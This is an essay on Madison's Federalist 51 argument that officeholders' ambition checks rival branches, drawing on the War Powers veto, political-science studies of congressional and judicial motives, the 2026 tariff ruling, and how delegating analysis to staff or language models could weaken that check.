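# Madison's argument that ambition checks ambition, when officeholders delegate judgment to AI

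## What did Madison expect ambition to do?

In the winter of 1787–88 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution. The fifty-first essay, published on 6 February 1788, proposes relying on officeholders' self-interest to stop the three branches of government (legislature, executive and courts) from taking one another's powers, because people who enjoy the powers of an office will fight to keep them. Madison and Hamilton both claimed to have written the essay, and the evidence in the text favours Madison.

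Ambition here means an officeholder's personal desire for power, standing or a place in history. Encroachment means an attempt by one branch to exercise a power that belongs to another. Officeholders now delegate part of their thinking in disputes between branches to artificial intelligence. A senator's aide, a White House lawyer and a judge's clerk can each ask an AI system to summarise a bill, find precedents and draft an objection, and all three may be using the same system. Does ambition still check ambition when officeholders did not do the analysis themselves and rival branches got theirs from the same system?

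### Why written limits were not enough

Madison's argument starts four essays earlier, in No. 47, which Liberty Fund's *Selections from the Federalist (Pamphlets)* reprints. There he called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". But he accepted partial overlaps, such as an executive veto over legislation. He read the French jurist Montesquieu, the standard authority on the subject, as objecting only where those who hold the whole power of one department also exercise the whole power of another. He also found that none of the state constitutions he examined kept the powers fully apart, although several declared them separate in sweeping language.

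In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison thought it would not be enough to mark the boundaries between the branches more precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers". He took his evidence from two states. In Virginia, Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had often decided rights that should have been left to the courts, and that its direction of the executive was "becoming habitual and familiar". In Pennsylvania, a council of censors, which the state constitution charged with looking for violations, found that the legislature had passed laws without the required advance printing, violated the right to jury trial and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Two states chosen by an advocate are weak evidence for a general rule, and Madison conceded that the Revolutionary War explained some of the Pennsylvania cases.

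Virginia's judges and executive depended on the legislature for their living, and some also needed its support to stay in office. Jefferson wrote that if the legislature took their powers, they would probably not resist, and that resistance would fail anyway because the legislature could enact the seizure as a statute that bound them. *Federalist* 51 tries to supply both the will and the legal power to resist that Virginia's officers lacked.

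Jefferson proposed letting the people settle the matter through a convention that any two branches could call by two-thirds votes. In *The Federalist 49* (1788), which most scholars credit to him, Madison accepted the principle and wanted the route kept open for "great and extraordinary occasions", but he expected it to fail as a routine remedy. Two branches could combine against the third. Frequent appeals would erode public respect for the government and stir up passions. Legislators, who were numerous and well known at home, would win over the public and be elected to the convention that was supposed to judge them.

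Madison also doubted the value of reviews at fixed intervals. In *The Federalist 50* (1788), he argued that the fear of censure ten or twenty years later would hardly stop a legislature eager to reach some favourite goal. Pennsylvania had tried such a review with its council of censors, whose members split into the same two parties on every question, even when the questions were unrelated. Madison took this as a sign that passion had replaced reason. He wrote that people who think coolly and freely about separate questions end up disagreeing about some of them.

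### The argument of Federalist 51

Madison begins *The Federalist 51* by arguing that if outside remedies cannot keep the branches apart, the "interior structure" of the government must. Each department, he wrote, "should have a will of its own", by which he meant that its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose executive, legislators and judges alike, through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". Madison relaxed it for judges because they need special qualifications, which the method of selection should be chosen to secure, and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

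Pay comes next. If the legislature controlled the salaries of the president and the judges, their independence in everything else "would be merely nominal".

These rules cover who chooses and pays an officeholder, but not where the officeholder gets facts, legal analysis or draft arguments. Madison did not raise that subject in the essay. A president who relied on the same analyst as Congress would satisfy both rules, as long as the president owed Congress neither job nor salary.

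Madison thought independence alone would not stop one department from absorbing the others. The "great security" lay in giving officeholders "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. Officeholders need both. A judge who resents an encroachment but has no lawful way to refuse it can only complain. Presidents may not use the legal powers they have, and Madison worried that even an absolute veto might not, on ordinary occasions, "be exerted with the requisite firmness".

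Madison then writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and adds that the "interest of the man" must be connected with "the constitutional rights of the place". He left the connection largely unexplained, but it is not hard to reconstruct. A president who wants to matter does so through the powers of the office, such as vetoing bills, commanding the armed forces and nominating judges. A bill that weakens the office would make the president matter less. A president who defends the office out of vanity therefore guards the constitutional boundary about as well as one who defends it on principle.

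Ambition leads officeholders to defend their branch only while the office is the main route to what they want. A senator who expects more from the party or a later career than from the Senate may be ambitious but have very little institutional motive, meaning a reason to defend the powers of one's own branch rather than one's party, policy or career. Scholars have strongly challenged Madison on this point.

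Madison described the whole policy as supplying, "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", meaning that rivalry makes up for a shortage of public spirit. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American separation of powers, points out that *The Federalist* takes a mixed view of human nature, and quotes No. 55 on the qualities in people that justify "a certain portion of esteem and confidence". Madison's design does not rely entirely on those qualities, and the same caution applies to good values that a company has tried to train into an AI system. Madison observed that governments already arranged lesser offices so that each person's private interest could be a sentinel over public rights. The image fits because a sentinel has to keep watch before there is anything to resist.

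Madison did not expect the branches to be evenly matched. In a republic, he wrote, the legislature "necessarily, predominates". He proposed dividing it into two houses elected in different ways, and strengthening the executive. He considered an absolute "negative", which the Teaching American History edition of *Federalist 51* explains is an older word for a veto. He worried that a president might use it timidly in ordinary times and treacherously in a crisis, although it seemed the natural defence. He suggested that a link between the president and the weaker house of the legislature might make up for these faults. The Constitution gives the president a limited veto, which two-thirds of each house can override.

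One of Madison's reasons for fearing the legislature holds even if, as many readers today would say, the president is the greater danger. Legislative powers are broad and hard to bound, so a legislature can "mask under complicated and indirect measures" what it takes from the other branches. Madison wrote that whether a given measure oversteps is often "a question of real nicety". Officeholders who want to keep a power can do little to defend it if they cannot see that they are losing it.

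The rest of the essay turns to a different danger, the oppression of one part of society by another. One protection would be a power independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch. Madison called this "a precarious security" because such a power might side with an unjust majority, or turn against both majority and minority. He preferred a large republic with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would rarely form. Although this passage is about factions rather than branches, it suggests that he would probably have distrusted a proposal to let a wise authority, answerable to nobody, settle disputes between the branches.

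### The five steps of a check

To check an encroachment, an officeholder has to notice it, judge it, decide to resist, build the objection, and persist when the other side pushes back. Madison did not separate these stages, but doing so makes it easier to see where ambition helps and where something else is needed.

| Step | Motive | Judgment | Legal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the encroachment | A reason to look closely | Seeing what a clause would do in practice | Access to the text or the facts |
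| Judge it | Little, though it can bias the answer | The main requirement | None |
| Decide to resist | The main requirement | Weighing cost and odds | None yet, but knowing they exist |
| Build the objection | Enough to put in the effort | The main requirement | A power that gives the objection force, such as a veto |
| Persist | The main requirement | New arguments as the dispute moves | Further lawful ways to contest the result |

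The War Powers Resolution of 1973 shows all five. After years of discontent over the Vietnam War, Congress set out to reclaim part of the power to make war. According to Teaching American History's *The War Powers Resolution and President Richard Nixon's Veto* (1973), the measure would make presidents report activities leading to hostilities and would set a deadline for removing the troops unless Congress approved. President Richard Nixon vetoed it on October 24, 1973, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

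The threat to presidential power was easy to notice because the bill's subject was in its title, though the details took some reading. In his message to the House, *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (1973), Nixon singled out two provisions. One would cut off certain presidential authorities after sixty days unless Congress extended them. The other would let Congress end certain authorities by concurrent resolution, a vote of both houses that does not go to the president for signature. Because the second provision bypassed the veto, it threatened the president's means of defending his power as well as the power itself.

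The two branches also disagreed about whose power it was. Nixon argued that presidents had properly exercised these authorities for almost 200 years, and that only a constitutional amendment could alter a branch's constitutional powers. Congress believed it was recovering power that belonged to it. Each side regarded the other as the encroacher, and ambition could not settle which of them was right, because that takes legal and historical judgment.

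The president then had to choose whether to fight the bill, since no law obliges a president to veto one that weakens the office. It had passed the Senate 75–20 and the House 238–122, according to Causes' *Congress Checked the President's Power to Send Troops to War*. Madison's theory predicts that a president would resist such a bill, and he did. But he gave only public reasons in his veto message, as presidents do, and a president with no personal ambition could have sent the same message. The veto is therefore consistent with Madison's theory but doesn't prove it.

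Nixon's objection to the War Powers Resolution took more skill to build than the decision to veto it. He put the constitutional argument first and said that it was sufficient alone. He then turned to the consequences, arguing that the sixty-day deadline would tempt an adversary to put off serious negotiation until the time ran out, and that the United States might escalate to achieve its aims before then. He named past crises, including Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, in which he thought the resolution could have prevented an effective response. He complained that Congress could strip a president of authority by "doing nothing and sitting still". He also made concessions, welcoming the section on consultation with Congress and proposing a non-partisan commission to study the war powers. These were all judgments, and they could obstruct the bill because Nixon had the legal power to return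 it unsigned.

Congress overrode the veto on November 7, by 284–135 in the House and 75–18 in the Senate, according to Causes. The House vote was four more than the required two-thirds. Nixon (1973) protested the same day in *White House Statement About House Action Overriding the War Powers Resolution Veto*, repeating his warning about allies and adversaries. The resolution became law, and presidents of both parties have disputed it since. Their continued objections are better evidence of an institutional motive than the veto was, because those presidents differed in party and policy but shared the office.

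### Handing judgment to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as useful. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A user types a request, perhaps pastes in a document, and the model generates a reply piece by piece. The reply may be a summary, a legal memorandum or a finished speech, and it may be fluent but wrong. The model holds no office and has no government career to protect.

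Delegated judgment is analysis, drafting or legal reasoning that someone or something else produces and an officeholder adopts. The officeholder keeps the legal authority. A president who relies on a model for a veto message still signs the message and answers for it.

How much judgment an officeholder delegates depends on the request. Asking a model to correct the grammar of a veto message delegates almost none. Asking whether a particular section takes away a presidential power delegates the second of the five steps, and asking for the best case against that section delegates much of the fourth. Asking the model to list everything in a thousand-page bill that the president might object to delegates the first step. That step is probably the riskiest to delegate, because a president cannot resist a loss the model left off the list. The decision to resist and the will to persist look safer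 because they depend mainly on motive, though they also depend on what the officeholder has learned from the other steps.

Delegation could upset Madison's design if an officeholder's ambition no longer shapes the judgments made for the office. In Madison's account, ambition makes people stubborn, but it also gives them a reason to reread a dull clause, question a harmless-sounding phrase and keep looking for a precedent after the obvious ones have run out. A president in Nixon's position, just as protective of the office's powers, might read a model's two-page summary instead of the resolution. If the summary left out the concurrent resolution, the president would not know to object to it. Clear instructions might make the model search as such a president would, but whether they do is an empirical question.

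The judgment could also change the motive. Suppose the president receives a complete summary from the model, along with an even-toned assessment that the sixty-day limit is probably lawful, that both houses have the votes and that a fight would do more harm than good. The president may stop wanting to resist. A different assessment could make a president who had been ready to sign want to resist. Madison knew that motives can change, and he warned that the legislature had many means of influencing those of the other departments. He also wrote that human reason is "timid and cautious, when left alone" and gains firmness in company. He was explaining why citizens trust long-established governments, but the remark fits an officeholder alone with a draft objection and an adviser, human or artificial, whose advice shows no alarm. A president who gives up at that point sends no veto message, and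 neither Congress nor the public can know that there was an objection to make.

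## Did officeholders' ambition check rival branches before AI?

AI advice can weaken an officeholder's will to resist rival branches only if the officeholder already had that will. Many scholars who have looked for it in American government think Madison promised too much.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, raised the doubt early, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He restated Madison's case as a series of linked hypotheses and examined each one. Two of these were that any person or group free of external checks will tyrannise over others, and that putting all government powers in the same hands removes those checks. Dahl replied that conscience and upbringing also restrain people, and that officials who face no rival branch may still fear voters, newspapers, unions and their own party. He thought Madison had overemphasised checks between officials and underemphasised the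 checks that a society with many independent groups already supplies. Britain's experience supports his view, since the prime minister's party normally controls both the cabinet and the House of Commons, yet the country has not become a tyranny.

Dahl was attacking the claim that separated branches prevent tyranny. Even if he was right, a president might still fight for the powers of the presidency. But by his argument, the fairly free government that Americans have had since 1789, or at least those whom the law treated as free, can't show that ambition restrained the branches, because social checks were operating throughout. Showing that ambition mattered requires looking at particular disputes and what the officeholders stood to gain.

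### What does an official gain from a stronger branch?

In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), the law professor Daryl Levinson asked whether officeholders' ambition leads them to check rival branches. He pointed out that a more powerful branch may do very little for the people who work in it, although judges and constitutional scholars often write as though branches seek power the way firms seek profit. A senator's salary does not rise when the Senate wins a dispute with the president. Voters care more about policy and party than about the Senate's powers, and a senator who wants a particular policy may get it sooner by letting the president act alone. Legislators can also benefit from giving power away, by passing a popular but vague law and leaving an agency to make the unpopular choices.

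The size of Congress also weakens each member's incentive to defend it. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth B to Congress as a whole and that its 535 members share the benefit equally. A member who leads the fight and suffers a personal loss c, for example from a primary challenge, comes out ahead only if B/535 is greater than c. Members who stay quiet get the same share without the loss. The divisor is one for a president and nine for a Supreme Court justice. This calculation is crude, since leading a fight can bring a member fame that the others don't share, but it suggests why presidents might defend their office more dependably than legislators defend theirs.

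Levinson and Richard Pildes then argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that party gave officeholders a stronger motive. Madison wrote before the United States had national parties, though he helped found one within a few years. Once parties existed, legislators in the president's party had reason to want the president to succeed. Levinson and Pildes therefore expected Congress and the president to compete hard when different parties controlled them (divided government) and much less when one party controlled both (unified government). One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. If party were the only motive, Congress would have had little reason to check the president for most of that time.

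New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* makes an extreme version of the argument. Its examples include the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. It claims that none of them would have happened under unified government, which is too strong. During the Second World War, Harry Truman, then a Democratic senator, led an investigation of waste in a Democratic administration's war contracts. In 1966 another Democrat, J. William Fulbright, held televised Senate hearings on Lyndon Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War.

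### Counting investigations

Systematic counts are better evidence than famous cases, but they do not all agree. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew found that highly publicized congressional investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990 were about as common under unified as under divided government. *Investigating the President* (2016), by Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, used far more data, covering nearly 13,000 days of investigative hearings from 1898 to 2014. It found more investigation under divided government in the House, and a weaker pattern in the Senate.

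Both findings could be right. Mayhew counted only the inquiries that made big news, and his period ended before the parties moved further apart. Neither count can separate careful oversight from harassment, or show what the members privately wanted. But if loyalty to Congress were the main motive, the number of House hearings should not depend so much on which party holds the White House.

Partisan investigations can still restrain a president. In a 2014 article, Kriner and Schickler compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings with polls taken between 1953 and 2006. They estimated that twenty extra days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by roughly two and a half points. A scandal could produce both the hearings and the bad polls, so they also ran a survey experiment. Charges of misconduct did more damage when respondents read that a congressional committee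 had made them than when the same charges weren't attributed to a committee. Congress can therefore hurt a president without passing a law, and an opposition member who only wants to help the party has good reason to try.

Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who concentrate on fights between the parties underestimate the constitutional importance of fights within them. He draws on the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and on efforts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security law. He disputes the common view that parties become more united internally as they move further apart, and concludes that whether government is unified or divided only partly explains relations between the branches. Trump's 2021 impeachment gives him some support, since ten House Republicans voted to impeach and seven Republican senators voted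 to convict. But his argument refines the party theory more than it supports Madison's, because a member who breaks with the president over ideology or electoral risk is not necessarily defending Congress.

### What separation does without rivalry

In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), Sunstein gives reasons to think that the separation of powers still has an effect when one party controls both elected branches. He divides the idea into six propositions, each of which bars one branch from exercising a power that belongs to another. For example, the legislature may not exercise executive power, and the executive may not exercise judicial power. He treats all six as distinct from checks and balances. Each needs its own defence, and each rests on an empirical judgment about how institutions are likely to behave that could be wrong.

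Sunstein's example from criminal law shows how the separation of powers can work without hostility between branches. Congress can make something a crime, but the executive branch decides whether to prosecute anyone for it. The government must therefore decide twice before it punishes a citizen. A prosecutor who declines a weak case protects that citizen without wanting to defeat Congress or expand the executive's power. Sunstein adds that the second decision is no benefit if the executive is corrupt or beholden to private groups. It also adds little protection if it merely repeats the first, so this safeguard requires separate judgment even where ambition plays no part.

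### When officials are loyal to their institution

David Fontana and Aziz Huq answered the sceptics more directly in *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law* (2018). They accept that party and ideology are powerful, but argue that some officials do act for the good of their institution. This loyalty may be sincere or may serve their careers. Hiring and promotion rules can select for it, and long service strengthens it, especially when people acquire skills that are worth little elsewhere. A clear mission and colleagues who share it also help.

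On this account, Congress is badly placed to check rival branches because its members come from rival parties, answer to different voters and have no single mission. Fontana and Huq's best example of Congress acting in its institutional interest is the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which cut the number of standing committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate. Many members lost a chairmanship or a committee seat so that Congress could supervise a growing executive more effectively. Fontana and Huq also cite Schickler's study of 42 changes to Congress's internal organisation between 1889 and 1990, which found that the interests of Congress or one of its chambers helped to motivate at least nine, often alongside party or personal motives. They concede that they had to go back some seventy years for a strong example.

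More recent examples of institutional loyalty come from the executive branch. In March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft, seriously ill in hospital, refused a White House request to reauthorise a surveillance programme that he considered legally flawed. In 2011 senior lawyers at the Defense and Justice Departments told President Barack Obama that he needed authorisation from Congress to continue air strikes in Libya, but he went ahead on other lawyers' advice. The officials in both cases were political appointees who resisted a president of their own party to defend their department's standards. Such loyalty can limit a branch from inside, whereas Madison had wanted presidents to protect their office against Congress.

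Vice President Dick Cheney fits Madison's description better. After the September 11 attacks, the George W. Bush administration claimed broad powers directly from the Constitution, although a largely sympathetic Congress would probably have granted many of them by statute. Cheney wanted to leave the presidency stronger than he had found it, and accepted political damage to do so. He had held similar views as a member of the House. He had been White House chief of staff before his election, and seems to have remained loyal to the executive after joining the legislature.

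Like Nixon's veto message, most public statements by officials reveal little about their motives. In 2016 Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, welcomed a court defeat for Obama's immigration programme as a victory for the separation of powers, but he also led the opposing party and disliked the policy. Fontana and Huq avoid this problem by choosing cases where loyalty to the institution seems to have left the official worse off in some way. Such cases show that the motive exists but not how common it is, and Fontana and Huq do not claim otherwise.

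### Why judges differ

Federal judges do not face election, in practice hold office for life, and cannot have their salaries cut. Most give up better-paid work to take the job. They gain influence over the law, and that influence depends on whether other people respect the courts. A judge who cares about personal standing therefore has a reason to protect the courts' standing, which is close to the connection Madison wanted.

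Protecting an institution may call for restraint. In 2012 Chief Justice John Roberts, a conservative whom Bush had appointed, voted to uphold Obama's healthcare law, reportedly after first intending to strike it down. Fontana and Huq think concern for the Supreme Court's reputation is a plausible explanation, though nobody outside the Court can confirm it. Critics say the Court is seeking more power. *Clarifying Judicial Aggrandizement* separates that charge from complaints about activist judges and identifies self-aggrandizement as the exceptional feature of the Roberts Court. The two views are compatible, because a justice who wants a powerful Court may avoid one damaging fight and still claim more authority in other cases.

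### The emergency tariffs of 2025 and 2026

A recent dispute over import taxes put the same presidential claim before Congress and the courts. Hickey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, explains that President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits in 2025. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026), the tariffs reached 25 per cent on goods from Canada and Mexico and 145 per cent on certain Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10 per cent for all trading partners. The Constitution gives Congress the power to lay taxes and duties, so the dispute was a clear test of whether legislators would defend their own power.

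Some members of Congress voted to check the president's use of tariffs. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canadian goods, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. Later that month a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49–49 tie. In October the Senate passed resolutions against both sets of tariffs. House Republican leaders, meanwhile, used the chamber's control of its own procedure to avoid a vote on its power to tax. The National Emergencies Act lets members force a vote after a fixed number of calendar days, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count towards that number. The House did not vote against the tariffs on Canadian goods until 11 February 2026, when a resolution passed by 219–211 with six Republicans in favour.

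Party loyalty explains most of these votes, but the law also discouraged resistance. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, the device Nixon had objected to in 1973. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot use such votes to bypass the president's veto, and Congress then changed the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents of the tariffs therefore needed two-thirds of both houses to override Trump, and they fell far short. Some members may have thought it pointless to offend the president over a measure that could not become law.

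The courts acted on claims by private businesses. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the government kept collecting them during the appeals, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA did not authorise them. Roberts wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute "cannot bear such weight", and that no earlier president had read the statute as giving that power. The opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Tariffs* (2026) reproduces, quotes *Federalist* 48 on Congress's sole access to "the pockets of the people".

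According to TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* (2026), Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents, while Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. Half of the Republican appointees, including two chosen by Trump, therefore voted against a Republican president. About one Republican in thirteen did the same in the first Senate vote, and fewer than one in thirty did in the House. These proportions are an imperfect measure of independence, because the justices were interpreting a statute and the legislators were making a political choice. Still, the gap is large, and it is consistent with the expectation that life tenure makes justices more independent.

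Institutional motive is only one explanation for the ruling. King, Farah and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, report that three conservative justices relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before the executive makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Conservatives had used the doctrine against environmental policies under Joe Biden, so those justices may simply have been applying it consistently. Roberts described the Court's motive as duty, writing, "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs," and adding that the Court claimed only its limited constitutional role (The Washington Times, 2026). The ruling protected a power of Congress, but it also confirmed the Court's authority to decide how much power Congress had given the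 executive.

One defeat is too little evidence to generalise from. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping 'Liberation Day' tariffs* (2026) calls the decision a rare rebuke after a year in which Trump had won a series of cases at the Court. The same day, Trump announced a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

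### The motives that AI could preserve or weaken

Presidents have the clearest motive to defend their institution's powers, because they use those powers themselves. Presidents of both parties have resisted the War Powers Resolution. The same motive encourages them to take powers from Congress, as the tariffs show, so an AI system that faithfully served a president's ambition would help the president take powers as well as defend them. Government lawyers have a separate motive to protect their department's standards and their own reputations. A president who replaced their advice with a model's would lose people who can refuse to sign.

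Judges have a motive to protect their courts' standing even when one party wins every election. They also need less ambition than other officeholders to get a dispute started. In the tariff cases, importers noticed the threat because they were paying the tariffs, and their lawyers built the objection. The judges still had to decide who was right and explain why. Delegating that work to AI could do the most harm, because a court's standing depends on people believing that the judges did it themselves.

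Members of Congress have mostly partisan motives for checking the president. Under divided government those motives can be strong, and a chamber controlled by the opposition can investigate. Under unified government the members most eager to resist are usually in the minority, and better AI analysis would strengthen their objections without giving them the votes. The majority has little institutional motive for AI to weaken, except among the few members willing to oppose a president of their own party. In April 2025 the resolution passed the Senate only because four Republicans voted for it. If human or AI advisers had persuaded two of them that the emergency was lawful and the fight hopeless, it would have failed.

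## How has ambition governed judgment delegated to human staff?

Officeholders delegated judgment to other people long before they could delegate it to AI. Members of Congress leave most bill writing to their aides, as Kao and Ji point out in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (2025). Supreme Court justices get research and first drafts from law clerks, recent law graduates who usually stay for a year. Presidents rely on the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. The executive branch normally treats OLC's legal opinions as binding.

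An officeholder's ambition can shape the work delegated to staff in three ways. Officeholders hire people who share their aims. Officeholders can help or harm an aide's career, which gives the aide a reason to serve them well. They can also read the aide's work and reject it.

### Hiring people who share the aim

Justice Anthony Kennedy at times let a group of prominent conservative lawyers and judges screen his clerkship applicants, according to *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019). He may have feared that liberal clerks would sway him. Judges in general seem to hire clerks who share their views. An earlier study by Bonica, Chilton and colleagues found a strong correlation between judges' ideology and their clerks', even though clerks as a group leaned left.

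Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, often included a liberal "counter-clerk" among his law clerks. A justice who wants his opinions to withstand criticism has a selfish reason to employ someone who will criticise the drafts first, so ambition can lead officeholders to choose aides who disagree with them.

Congressional staff carry out a member's aims more fully on some subjects than on others. Kao and Ji used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which covered roughly 15,000 aides, about 2,800 of whom changed offices. If one office writes fewer bills after an aide leaves and another writes more after the same aide arrives, the aide probably made the difference. By this method, they estimated that aides accounted for about 40 per cent of the gap in bills between high-output and low-output offices. The number of bills is a poor measure of their quality, but Kao and Ji also estimated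 where each office's bills fell on a left-right scale. Representatives accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between offices on that scale, and aides tended to moderate members at the extremes of their party. On a second scale, which captures less partisan disagreements and is hard for scholars to interpret, aides accounted for nearly 80 per cent.

A plausible reading is that members keep control of the issues their voters watch and leave more of the others to staff. Few voters care about Congress's own powers, so aides may also have considerable say in disputes over those powers, although Kao and Ji did not test this.

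### Careers and reputations

An aide who wants to rise in Congress needs a reputation for competence and loyalty. So does one who plans to become a lobbyist, since lobbying firms pay for connections to members. But an aide's tie to any one member is fairly weak. Kao and Ji report that the average House aide earns just under $45,000 a year and leaves Congress after a little more than two years. A House member may employ at most 18 full-time aides, so promotion often means moving to another member's office. More productive aides have shorter careers in Congress. An aide therefore has reason to please the present boss, the next one and perhaps a future employer outside government that wants something from Congress.

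Committee staff work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member, who can hire and dismiss them, and they take over much of the work once a bill reaches a committee. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) examined the staff that House members employed from 1994 to 2013 in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*. Members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, but most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have the procedural powers to use good advice, and to the newest members, who lack experience of their own. Madison argued that officeholders need constitutional means as well as motives, and that applies here too, because expert staff are less useful to a member who cannot get a hearing scheduled.

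Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) have reputations outside the White House to protect. In August 2002 the office signed a memorandum that defined torture very narrowly and claimed that Congress could not restrict interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. One might expect such a broad claim of presidential power from an office whose head the president chooses. Jack Goldsmith, a conservative whom the same president put in charge of OLC in 2003, decided that the reasoning was badly flawed and withdrew the memorandum in June 2004. He submitted his resignation at the same time, which made it awkward for the White House to overrule him. A president gains from such an adviser even when the advice is unwelcome, because courts and later administrations are more likely to respect opinions from an office that sometimes tells the president no. But the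 president cannot count on having such an adviser, and the 2002 memorandum stood for nearly two years.

### Reviewing the work

Reviewing an aide's work keeps an officeholder in charge only if they can tell good work from bad. Otherwise the officeholder has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but an aide with better information may have the real authority. Supreme Court justices should be unusually good reviewers, since they know far more law than their clerks. William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became chief justice, dismissed the idea that an eminent judge would abandon his views because "a stripling clerk just graduated from law school tells him to."

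Bonica and colleagues tested whether clerks nevertheless change votes. They measured clerks' ideology from their political donations, which they found for 72 per cent of the 1,599 clerks who served between 1960 and 2009, and compared it with 66,209 votes by the justices. The difficulty is that conservative justices hire conservative clerks, so the two would vary together even if clerks had no influence. A simplified version of their model is

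y = βc + d

where y is the share of a justice's votes in a term that were conservative, c is the average ideology of that justice's clerks, d is the justice's own leaning, which nobody can observe directly, and β is the clerks' influence. Comparing one term with the next gives

Δy = βΔc + Δd

Justices usually chose their clerks one or two terms ahead, so a change in the clerks reflects what the justice thought earlier. It should be unrelated to any new shift in the justice's views, apart from long-run trends, which the study allowed for. The remaining variation in clerks gives an estimate of β.

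The estimated effect was small. Clerks who were one standard deviation more conservative raised a justice's share of conservative votes by about one percentage point. A justice's most conservative and most liberal teams of clerks differed by an average of 1.96 units on the ideology scale, so replacing the most liberal team with the most conservative would raise the share by about two points, which is roughly 4 per cent more conservative votes. The effect was much larger in the cases that mattered most: 17 per cent in those that reached the front page of the *New York Times*, 22 per cent in those that *Congressional Quarterly* rated as legally major, and 12 per cent in those that closely divided the justices. In all other cases it was close to zero.

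If justices were letting clerks decide for them, clerks should have the most influence in minor cases, but they seem to have swayed justices in major ones. Bonica and colleagues therefore think that clerks persuade justices. The inference is indirect, and most of the donations came after the clerkships, when some clerks' politics may have changed. Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, had used the party loyalties of 532 former clerks to estimate that clerks had about a third as much effect as the justices' own ideology. Bonica and colleagues' later estimate is more believable because it allows for justices whose views change over time. It also suggests that close attention does not protect an officeholder from an aide's influence, since justices presumably read most carefully in major cases.

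Members of Congress often cannot check what their aides tell them. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016 what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. They compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district or state, drawn mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people. Among the aides, 91 per cent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The opinion estimates also have errors, of up to about seven percentage points on the emissions question, but 72 per cent of the aides who answered that question were off by more.

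Aides to members in tight races were generally no more accurate than aides to members in safe seats, although ambition should have prevented these mistakes, because a politician who misreads the voters may lose the next election. Aides' guesses leaned towards their own opinions, and those with more contact with business and conservative groups guessed less accurately. The survey also included a list experiment, in which aides could admit something awkward indirectly by reporting only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some aides' lists had an extra statement, that they had changed their view of legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. The difference in average counts between aides who received the longer list and those who didn't implied that the extra statement was true of about 45 per cent.

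Only 101 aides from 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6 per cent, so the 45 per cent figure in particular is rough. But the finding is consistent with the limits on how well members can review their aides' work. A member who asks an aide what the district thinks has few ways of knowing if the answer is wrong. The aide may not know either, since a loyal aide can still be mistaken.

### Why Congress hired its own analysts

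Congress had the same trouble with the executive's figures. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 made the president responsible for proposing a yearly budget and created what is now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress had no comparable source of budget and economic information. Roll Call's *The Budget Act Comes of Age* (2014) quotes a Republican on the Budget Committee, who recalled that "There was only one scorekeeper: the OMB." A legislator who suspected that the White House had understated a programme's cost had no other official estimate to cite.

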